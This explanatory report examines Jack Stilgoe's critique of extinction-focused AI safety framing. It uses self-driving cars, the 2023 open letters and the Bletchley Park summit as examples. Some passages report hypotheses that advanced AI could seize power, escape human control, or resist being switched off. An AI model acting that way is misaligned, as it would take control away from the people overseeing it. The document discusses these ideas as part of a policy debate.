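# Jack Stilgoe's critique of existential-risk framing and the "AI safety" agenda

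## Who Jack Stilgoe is and what the 2023 debate was about

Jack Stilgoe is a professor of science and technology policy at University College London (UCL) who studies how societies govern new technologies. He criticizes the view, which became prominent in 2023, that the gravest danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is human extinction and that policy should start from there. *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, an article in the magazine The Oxford Scientist, described him late that year as critical of much of the focus on existential risk. His objection is more political than technical. It concerns framing, the choice of what counts as the problem, which also affects who seems competent to solve it. The makers of AI look like the people to ask if the problem is that a machine might escape their control, but more like an interested party if the problem is unfair policing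 software or the power of a few companies.

### Career

Stilgoe's discipline, science and technology studies, examines how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. He has both studied science policy and helped to make it. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's profile, *Jack Stilgoe*, he went from UCL to the think tank Demos, where he ran projects and worked with organisations including the Food Standards Agency, the European Space Agency and Pfizer. He then moved to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, where he ran the study that produced *The Scientific Century*, a report on science policy.

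Back at UCL, he wrote *Experiment Earth* (2015), about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale), and *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020). From 2019 to 2022 he led Driverless Futures, a publicly funded project on self-driving vehicles. The Centre for Climate Repair's *Jack Stilgoe* page lists him on the leadership team of Responsible AI UK, a research programme supported by the state funder UK Research and Innovation. That programme's page, RAi UK's *Professor Jack Stilgoe*, lists him as a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute and a trustee of the Royal Institution, so he is well inside the British science establishment whose handling of AI he criticises.

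### Responsible innovation, with self-driving cars as the example

The idea behind most of this work came out of geoengineering. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten drew on their involvement with one of the first major research projects in that field, funded by the UK Research Councils. They proposed that anyone governing a new technology should attend to four things: anticipation (thinking ahead about effects), reflexivity (questioning purposes and assumptions), inclusion (bringing in the public) and responsiveness (changing course as a result). The Research Councils now use a version of the framework. The easiest way to see what Stilgoe wants from these abstract terms is to look at self-driving cars.

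Stilgoe's work on self-driving cars is an example of anticipation. In *Seeing Like a Tesla*, Stilgoe (2017) thought the harder questions were about the future worlds the cars would bring, while much of the discussion about governing them had centred on whether they would crash less often than human drivers. He uses the ordinary car as a precedent. His 2018 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, retells the historian Peter Norton's account of American streets in the 1920s, when the motor industry persuaded cities to reorganise their roads and people on foot became "pedestrians" or, if they broke the new rules, "jaywalkers". Road deaths eventually passed 50,000 a year. Cars also brought sprawl, freeways through city centres and the decline of passenger railways, which a count of crashes would not have measured.

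When a prototype Volvo lost its way in Los Angeles in 2015, the executive on board told the city's mayor to "paint the bloody roads". The executive was joking, but Stilgoe took the remark as a company passing a cost to the public for a product that richer people would enjoy first. He thinks the range of possible futures is vast, so anticipation in this sense is different from prediction. It leaves room for thinking about extinction as one possible future among many, but it counts against settling on a single future early and planning everything around it.

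Reflexivity requires the people in charge to examine their own assumptions, including the assumption that they have picked the right problem. Stilgoe's example is the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a truck on a Florida highway in May 2016 while on Autopilot. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver. The federal road-safety regulator also faulted Brown, because he should have been watching. Only the third body to investigate, the National Transportation Safety Board, looked properly at how Brown and the car had behaved together. Brown had spent 37 and a half minutes of his journey on Autopilot, with his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. The investigators could establish that the car had failed to detect the truck, but not why.

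In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe concludes from the aftermath that institutions find it easier to blame the public's ignorance or lack of trust than to question their own commitments. Engineers who attribute crashes to human error tend to prescribe more automation, and a company that keeps its data to itself learns in private.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had a serious answer to critics of Autopilot. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and he claimed that Autopilot would save about half of them if everyone had it. By that reasoning, delaying Autopilot would lead to more deaths. Stilgoe replied that the transition would be messy and would change the world as well as the car. He added that people reasonably expect more of complex, centralised systems than of individual drivers, which is why no airline could survive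 with the safety record of cars. He also pointed out that Autopilot would never be universal, since it seemed likely to go to people who were already well-off. This last point directly challenges Musk's estimate, which assumes that everyone has Autopilot. Stilgoe uses the other two to argue that the estimate wouldn't settle the matter even if it were correct.

Inclusion means asking people outside the industry about more than whether they would buy the product. At the end of 2021, Tennant, Stares and colleagues, including Stilgoe, surveyed 4,860 people in the UK "as citizens" rather than as potential customers (*Driverless Futures?*, 2022). Of these, 52% thought companies should develop self-driving vehicles and 39% did not. But more than 70% expected the companies to benefit most, only 13% thought poor people would gain more than rich people, and 66% wanted the vehicles on the road only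 if a clear majority of the public supported it. Some 86% said it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with fewer than half of the 80 experts who took a shorter version of the survey.

Tennant and colleagues conclude that more information will not remove such differences, although companies tend to hope it will. Their results call for some caution because the public respondents came from online panels and the experts were largely people the researchers knew or heard of through contacts. Still, the gap over labelling is wide, and it concerns a question that engineers on their own might never have thought to poll people about.

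Responsiveness is the ability to change course. Stilgoe and the engineer John McDermid helped to shape official advice on this in the UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), which its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation prepared. The centre recommended that regulators decide which changes to a car's performance are big enough to require fresh authorisation. A company that turned a trial into a real service, say by removing the safety driver, would face renewed safety checks. Companies would have to share safety data in a common format, regulators could withdraw a vehicle's authorisation in severe cases, and a standing committee with lay members would advise on ethics and safety.

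The centre also excluded several long-term issues that Stilgoe's idea of anticipation is meant to cover, including jobs, land use, regional inequality and the environment. The agenda narrowed even though nobody had been talking about extinction.

### The terms of the argument

By the time chatbots became famous, Stilgoe had a settled set of questions for any new technology. He had also noticed the extremes of talk about machine learning, and in a conference abstract, *Responsible innovation as social learning*, he remarked on its "grand promises of hype and doom".

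An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The second category covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Its critics often use the name only for the part of the field concerned with extinction and loss of control, so the two sides can misunderstand each other.

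Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend it to have. The fear of extinction rests mostly on the possibility of failing at this. According to The Oxford Scientist, AI researchers such as Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think that systems may soon become more capable than humans while nobody knows how to align them. The systems might then seize power, or people might gradually hand it over and be unable to take it back.

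Alignment also has a more modest, everyday meaning. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* describes how companies train a finished language model further, partly to bring its behaviour into line with "developer values and user expectations". Anyone who has read Stilgoe will notice that the values named here are the developer's.

The same paper defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. In 2023 this mainly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but the category changes as the technology advances. The definition excludes powerful systems built for a single kind of task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. So it also excludes single-purpose programs that sort mortgage applications or match faces for the police, and many of the harms that critics complain about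 come from such programs.

### 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. A week later Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signatories also included Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The letter had more than 30,000 signatories by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the pause never happened.

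On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Downing Street had not publicly used the word "existential" about AI before.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the three executives who had just met Sunak.

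In June Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. It took place on 1 and 2 November and was meant to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", according to *The UK AI Safety Summit* (Tasioulas, Thomaz and colleagues, 2023). A week before it opened, Sunak warned in a speech of weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said humans could lose control of AI only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

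British academics were divided over the May statement. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collected comments from ten of them. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, saw no existential threat "or any evidence for one" and said that looking for such risks distracted from biased systems already used in policing and job interviews. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the industry's warnings a "distraction technique" that shifted blame from companies to machines. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz worried about the erosion of democracy, a problem she thought certain chief executives would rather not face.

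Those three explicitly made the charge of distraction. Nello Cristianini of Bath objected instead that the signatories had not described a single path by which eight billion people would die, and he thought it was up to them to do so. He also noticed that the March letter had listed various forms of discrimination and injustice. The May sentence omitted them, although its preamble acknowledged other serious risks.

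Others in the group were more sympathetic. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College argued that it was prudent to treat extinction caused by AI as a threat if nobody could prove it impossible. That is a weak test, since very few disasters can be proved impossible. Tony Cohn of Leeds argued more convincingly that planning should start now because international regulation takes years to negotiate, though he did not expect human-level AI soon. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London wanted the extinction risk discussed and mitigated, but ranked misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power above it.

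Cohn's point also answers part of a widely shared criticism from outside Britain. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was a long way off, more urgent harms should come first. This overlooks a danger that is some years away but takes years to prepare for. Lazar and colleagues made a stronger point when they asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building such systems at all, which is the kind of question Stilgoe asks.

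Some British academics thought the dismissals of existential risk from AI had gone too far. In August the philosopher Huw Price (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to journalists calling the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoting critics who likened belief in it to a religion.

### Stilgoe's three claims

Stilgoe has made his case in several essays, and in an interview as early as 2017. He makes three claims, and a reader can accept any one without the others. All three could be true even if extinction is possible.

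One criticism is that talk of extinction narrows the debate. While people argue over whether AI could kill everyone, they spend less time on what it is for, who gains from it and whether the public wants it. The move from the March letter to the one-sentence statement in May fits this criticism, though any statement that short would leave most things out.

Stilgoe also holds that such talk puts technologists at the centre, because the people who build the systems appear to be the only ones who understand the danger. Sunak's meeting with three chief executives is slight evidence for this. A better test is whom a government invites, whom it listens to and who writes the rules once it takes the danger seriously.

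Stilgoe's remaining claim is that focusing on extinction leads people to neglect present harms and democratic control. This includes what this report calls the distraction claim, that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to the damage AI does now. Sharkey, Aitken and Véliz all treated this as obvious in May 2023, but it is an empirical claim about how attention works. It could be false even if Stilgoe is right about who dominates the debate, because people who become afraid of one danger from a technology may well start to notice others.

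## His argument against putting extinction first

Stilgoe set out the core of this argument in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). The institute later published the letter calling for a pause. The other guest, Andrew Maynard, was a physicist who ran a risk laboratory at Arizona State University, and the two agreed so often that Stilgoe apologised for it at the end. In two later essays for the journal Science, Stilgoe added questions to ask about AI and a complaint about where attention goes.

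### Risks without probabilities

When the host asked for a definition of risk, Maynard gave the one regulators use, which combines the harm something could do with the probability that it will. Stilgoe replied that with new technologies people typically know "almost nothing" about the probabilities or even the range of possible outcomes.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives the best reason to put extinction on the agenda even though nobody can calculate the risk. Price's rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was attacking a Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, and he does not mention Stilgoe, but the rule applies to anyone who wants to set the danger aside.

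Price borrows part of his case from the philosopher Heather Douglas. The burden of proof in an emergency room or a criminal court depends on which mistake is worse. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after engineers had warned that cold weather would damage the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he offers that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everybody.

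Suppose experts on AI disagree as widely as the people at NASA did, so that the chance of extinction might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 and nobody can tell which. Multiplying those chances by the world's roughly eight billion people gives 80 million expected deaths on the first estimate and 80,000 on the second. The aviation standard of 1 in 10 million would give 800. Both estimates are far above that, so the danger deserves attention whichever one is right. To dismiss it, someone would have to be confident that the true chance was below 1 in 10 million, and they cannot be if they think the probabilities are unknowable.

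The comparison is rough, because the aviation figure is per flight and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. It also assumes that the chance is not something like one in a trillion, and for this Price relies on the standing of the people giving the warning, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* also objects that giving extinction an "infinite cost" would be like devoting all our technology to deflecting a meteor with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth. But Price's rule does not need an infinite cost. If the meteor would kill everyone, the same arithmetic gives 8,000 expected deaths, which is a good reason to fund some astronomers but not to reorganise civilisation.

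Stilgoe's point is stronger as an argument about priorities. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, a figure between 80,000 and 80 million. So extinction by AI is either a much smaller problem than one year of road deaths or a much larger one, depending on an estimate that nobody can check. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, would settle the question by counting all the people who might otherwise be born, but that requires a moral premise as well as a number.

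Not knowing the odds of extinction is therefore quite a good reason not to put it first, though it doesn't justify ignoring it. Stilgoe's own idea of anticipation supports this, because people can start preparing for a danger without knowing its probability. Price wants the same community to work on near and distant dangers together, and does not ask for extinction to come first.

### Who gains when the technology works

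Stilgoe also said on the podcast that people who talk only about risk forget about technology going right. A technology that works as intended still benefits some people more than others, usually the powerful. Maynard suggested that inequality could count as a risk, since he defines risk as a threat to anything people value. Stilgoe thought calling it a social risk "isn't quite getting there". In his view, society gets to discuss the risks, while innovators decide what the benefits are and who receives them.

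Maynard himself gave the example of a drug with minimal side effects that only a few very rich people can afford. Its maker can truthfully call it low-risk, and the question of who gets it never comes up. His broader definition of risk would include that question, but he says regulators typically use the narrower one.

Stilgoe's first essay for Science, *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI*, came out in August 2023 and turned this concern into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum was the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, and who later became a critic of his own field. The older Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human being. Stilgoe wanted to judge AI by its public value instead, beginning with two questions of Weizenbaum's: "Is it good? Do we need it?" IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* lists the six that make up the proposed test:

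- Who will benefit?
- Who will bear the costs?
- What will the technology mean for future generations?
- What will it do to economies, to international security and to our sense of what it is to be human?
- Is it reversible?
- What limits should there be on its use?

IGC Publishing objects that Stilgoe's proposed test is not a test, because it has no marking scheme, two people could apply it to the same system and get different results, and its questions take moral judgements for granted. This is a fair complaint about the name. But Stilgoe said in 2017 that he regarded such questions as political rather than merely technical, and people are supposed to disagree about political questions.

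A bigger difficulty for Stilgoe is that his six questions give no reason to play extinction down, and someone who fears it could adopt them all without giving anything up. Extinction is the least reversible outcome, and it would leave no future generations to ask about. The first two questions also matter more if the danger is real. If the executives who signed the May 2023 statement were right, their companies would take much of the gain from building these systems while eight billion people shared the risk. The one-sentence statement did not address this question of distribution. Lazar and colleagues came close to it when they wrote that, historically, the greatest risks have come from the people who control a technology.

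### "More AI not less AI"

Late in the podcast the host asked about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Maynard thought it made no sense to spend millions on a hypothetical threat at the expense of problems such as algorithmic bias. Stilgoe agreed that the balance was much too far towards "the speculative and long-term". He explained that superintelligence presents very interesting engineering problems, and that scientists who meet to assess a risk tend to frame it so that the solution is scientific or technical. He said the answer in discussions of superintelligence was normally "more AI not less AI", with engineers delivering it rather than politicians governing it.

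He had made a similar complaint about the trolley problem, the puzzle of whom a self-driving car should hit if it must hit someone. His objection was that engineers and philosophers can discuss it among themselves without asking what kind of transport people want. The campaign against autonomous weapons gave him more hope because it called for action from the people who control armed forces.

Stilgoe's remark about the safety researchers was largely right for 2017, and one of their allies confirms it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who says his heart is on the AI safety side, recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that talk of slowing AI down used to be more or less taboo among safety researchers, who were afraid of looking like Luddites. The taboo began to lift around 2022, and by 2024 many of them felt that solving alignment would not be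 enough and that someone might have to slow AI down. Stilgoe's hosts had asked for that in their pause letter, so the remark no longer fits the whole field. It fits the leading companies better, since their chiefs, as Häggström puts it, give "at least lip service" to safety and race ahead anyway.

Warnings about extinction could be true even if they benefit AI companies, just as fires are a real danger even though fear of them helps companies sell smoke alarms. Some critics still treat the warnings as suspect because they suit the companies. Stilgoe came close to this view when he said that makers of self-driving cars find it "extremely convenient" to define risks in ways that suit their ambitions.

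Self-interest does affect how far someone's word should be trusted. But anyone who discounts the executives entirely still has to answer Russell and Hinton. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely. It also points out that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down their risks. The Challenger figures fit that pattern, since the managers' estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower than the engineers'. If self-interest is distorting what AI companies say about extinction, they could easily be understating the danger.

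The point about framing still holds despite all this because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, or even on whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, the people who build the systems may know best how they could fail, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should run, or whether to build the systems at all. This is the soundest part of Stilgoe's case, and it leads naturally to his later interest in citizens' assemblies, groups chosen by lottery to deliberate on the public's behalf.

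### The oxygen in the room

Stilgoe's second essay for Science, "Technological risks are not the end of the world" (2024), opens with a scene from the film Oppenheimer. General Groves asks whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the world, and Oppenheimer tells him that the chance is "near zero". That answer is uncomfortable under Price's rule because, with everyone alive at stake, even a small difference in the probability matters a great deal. The physicists had equations for the reaction they were worried about, but nobody has anything comparable for AI. In the scene, a scientist and a general also settle the matter on behalf of everyone else, which is close to what bothers Stilgoe about AI.

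Häggström cites the essay for the complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room" and so leaves everyday harms neglected. He replies that the total amount of attention may not be fixed. Suppose newspapers run 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 20 about extinction and 80 about present harms. If the total stays at 100 and extinction rises to 50, present harms fall to 50. But if alarm about extinction raises the total to 150, present harms can rise to 100. Only evidence can show which happened. Häggström thinks the early studies somewhat favour the second outcome, though he does not consider them conclusive.

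Swoboda and colleagues analyse the complaint more formally. In their reconstruction, it holds only if talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, turns corporate talk towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist. These effects must also draw effort away from present harms. They find little support for most of these claims. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

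Their answer about executives is weaker. They argue that technology bosses were already prominent because of their money and power, not because of talk of extinction. That is probably true, but Stilgoe can object to the bosses' dominance whatever caused it. They also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might start by cleaning up training data, which on some views of existential risk would achieve nothing. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check their evidence but not to reject it.

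Attention has also shifted since Stilgoe wrote, so if existential risk did crowd out other issues, it did not do so for long. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* observes that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after two years in which international meetings had concentrated on safety.

For Häggström, the more important question is whether the danger is real. Like Hinton and Bengio, he fears that machines may outstrip people before anyone can align them. He adds that almost any goal would give such a machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. He admits that this last claim is "not literally proven" but thinks ignoring it would be foolish. Some loss of attention to bias might be justified if he is right, but if he is wrong, the attention given to extinction is wasted even if research on bias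 loses no funding. Stilgoe's argument about framing holds either way, but his complaint about lost attention depends heavily on whether the danger is real.

### What counts as AI safety

Stilgoe also treats AI safety as a field devoted to remote and speculative disasters. The word he used in 2017, "long-term", is now out of date. Häggström notes that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the critical breakthrough about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. He suggests dropping the term. Whether the field is speculative depends on who is counted as part of it.

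Stilgoe's description fits the AI safety community well. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism and the study of existential risk. Members find one another through web forums and career advice, and they make forecasts, write research papers and run prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into such causes. His exchange later went bankrupt, but the community carried on, with members spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside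 academia, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that few of the AI safety papers they reviewed directly discussed existential risk. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed up citations from 11 influential papers, and ended with 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail when their data are messy or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk.

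These results conflict less than they seem to. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints and all web forums, where much of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe does its work. They also searched for words beginning with "robust", which was bound to bring in a lot of ordinary engineering. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it missed any later research prompted by that year's excitement. Their paper does show that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, and that dismissing "AI safety" as speculation means dismissing that work too.

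A paper on noisy data would do little to reassure Stilgoe. Police can still use a face-recognition system without authorisation, even if it copes perfectly with bad lighting. AI safety research as a whole is less speculative than its critics suppose, but most of it is still engineering, so his point about who gets to define the problem applies there too.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose to settle the matter by defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition covers work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power. They think most safety researchers would accept it if asked, but often speak and act as though only future catastrophes counted. Where the boundary is drawn matters in practice because it helps determine who counts as an expert and whom governments consult. Stilgoe makes nearly the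 same argument about framing, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to bring the people who study social harms into AI safety so that politicians consult them too.

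## The Bletchley Park summit and who decides about AI

Stilgoe claims that talk of extinction narrows the debate and puts technologists in charge. The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 is a good test of both claims, because a government that took catastrophic risk seriously had to decide what to discuss and whom to invite. Stilgoe warned beforehand that the summit might exclude civil society groups such as charities, unions and campaigners, but he softened his criticism once it was under way.

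### The scope and the guest list

The government first planned a narrower summit than the one it held. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, recalled an early proposal that was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". He said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* that officials took feedback over the summer and added subjects such as misinformation on a scale that could damage democracy. The government started with a narrow focus partly because it feared human extinction, but also because the EU and the United States were already working on regulation and Britain could offer to fill a gap in knowledge about frontier AI.

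In a parliamentary answer before the summit, published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the government defined the summit's subject as risks "created or significantly exacerbated by the most powerful AI systems". Programs built for a single kind of task counted only if they had dangerous capabilities, which excluded loan-scoring software. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, Nicole Wheeler, who works on biosecurity at the University of Birmingham, gave biological design software as an example of a single-task program that did count.

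Wheeler thought this focus was right for a two-day meeting about problems that had emerged suddenly and received little attention. But she regretted that the government had moved away from "foundation models", a wider category that includes many systems already on the market. The frontier also keeps moving, so restrictions could stop applying to a model as soon as a noticeably better one came along, even though the older model was no less harmful than before.

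Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, defended the decision to invite only the biggest AI companies. In comments reported by Tech Monitor, he wrote that the summit was about frontier risk, so the right companies to invite were those building the most powerful models. This shows very clearly how the summit's framing determined who was invited as an expert. Clifford's aim was nearly the opposite of what critics feared, though. He wanted companies with potentially dangerous systems to face more scrutiny and everyone else to be free to innovate. Whether companies invited to answer questions end up giving the advice depends a lot on who else attends.

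The government's guest list named 40 technology-industry organisations and 46 academic and civil-society ones, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*. On those numbers industry did not have a majority. But the second category combines computer scientists with human rights campaigners, and the counts are weak evidence of who had shaped the agenda.

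More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners thought the balance was wrong and sent Sunak an open letter two days before the summit, as described in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The Trades Union Congress (TUC) organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit "a closed door event" at which the companies that built frontier systems were seeking to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm were people being fired by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

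The signatories told Sunak that dealing with today's harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They did not explain how, and rules on loan decisions would do little to stop a machine from escaping human control. Still, a regulator with the power to inspect a bank's software and the staff to understand it would be better prepared to inspect a frontier model than one starting from nothing.

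### What happened inside

The first day had eight roundtables. Three were about dangers from frontier models: misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. A fourth was about effects on society, including crime, elections and global inequality. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

Stilgoe's critique fits this programme fairly well. Only one of the four sessions on risk was mainly about society, and no session covered what workers or the public should do. The critique fits the choice of chairs less well, because none of them ran an AI company. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the chairs as ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain, the British government's chief scientific adviser, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from Stanford, the Carnegie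 Endowment and the Partnership on AI.

The summit's roundtable on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out for future models. It suggested that governments might restrict some parts of frontier development, or even pause them. The Oxford Scientist reported that a moratorium was conspicuously missing from the summit's discussions, but this group evidently discussed something close to one. Its suggestion does not fit Stilgoe's 2017 complaint that people worried about superintelligence always wanted "more AI not less AI".

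The society group, chaired by the Stanford policy researcher Marietje Schaake, described a threat to democracy, human rights and equality as "existential". Its members wanted governments to involve a wide range of citizens in decisions about how AI is used, for example through advisory boards. The scientists' group warned about the concentration of power and said AI vendors should have to prove their products are safe. In a speech in London, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, similarly urged attention to near-term risks. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted how close this was to what civil society had been saying.

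The summit's main result was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, but they also committed to human rights, fairness, privacy and reducing bias. British experts disagreed about which concerns the Declaration emphasised. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Tony Cohn of Leeds thought it concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level on most intellectual tasks) when problems such as deepfakes in elections were more urgent. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed it for moving away from "science fiction inspired existential risks".

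The Bletchley Declaration was much weaker on who would make the rules. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed out that the governments only "encourage" companies to be transparent, which he took as a sign that they were keeping regulation voluntary. Marc de Kamps of Leeds thought the declaration was not explicit enough about engaging the public.

During the summit, Stilgoe said in PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* that he was "pleasantly surprised". He had watched the plenary on a live stream and was pleased to see civil society given space at the main event. He thought policymakers had listened to early criticism, so that "the range of issues, the range of people" was much broader than he and others had feared. He made a similar comment on social media about the range of risks in the Declaration. He worried that the technology industry would treat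 the agreement as "job done" and ask everyone to trust it, and he wanted permanent arrangements to keep a broad range of people involved.

Stilgoe was less impressed by Sunak's decision to hold a public conversation with Elon Musk after the summit. He told PoliticsHome that the government might care more about being seen to take part than about "asking the questions that matter to people", and that a prime minister who was serious about policy would have "invited different people". A Savanta poll for the same outlet found that 55% of the British public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

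Bletchley therefore counts against the strongest version of the claim about narrow debate. The existential framing narrowed the first plan, but critics widened it within a few months, and Stilgoe himself said so. The claim about control has more support. Civil society was represented at the summit, but some of its representatives still felt the need to issue a joint call for regulation, published in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. Others were limited to the AI Fringe, a parallel series of events meant to broaden the discussion beyond frontier AI. The Oxford Scientist doubted that much of it reached the delegates behind the police fences.

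### The case for the summit

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford, argued that critics were comparing the summit with an ideal, when the alternative "was not a better event" but no event at all. His argument works well against anyone who thinks Sunak should not have held the summit, but less well against the open letter, because the government could have invited more trade unionists and still held it.

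RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* offers a better defence of the narrow scope. The United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were already working on the wider social questions, so a meeting about extreme risks filled a gap. The summit also led to a panel that produced the International AI Safety Report. But this division of labour only works if the social questions are also addressed, and a prime minister's summit attracts far more attention than an OECD working group.

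Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a programme on AI at Cambridge, welcomed the Declaration in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) as an important step. He was heartened that countries from Kenya to China had agreed on something so significant. Despite his ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he insisted that a focus on the frontier "must not detract from" work on concrete harms, many of which already affect vulnerable people. He had also helped to review the safety policies that six leading companies released before the summit, and found that they lacked important detail. He wanted academics, civil society and governments to oversee them, which is much the same as what Stilgoe wants.

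### Citizens' assemblies

Stilgoe made his own proposal nine months later in a third essay for Science, *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (Stilgoe, 2024). It begins with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who told an American television audience in 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Stilgoe answered that if AI really is the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies.

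That answer does not refute Schmidt, because outsiders might not understand AI even if the decisions are too important for insiders to make alone. Stilgoe also needs the argument in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that experts can explain what is possible, but only public deliberation can establish what is desirable.

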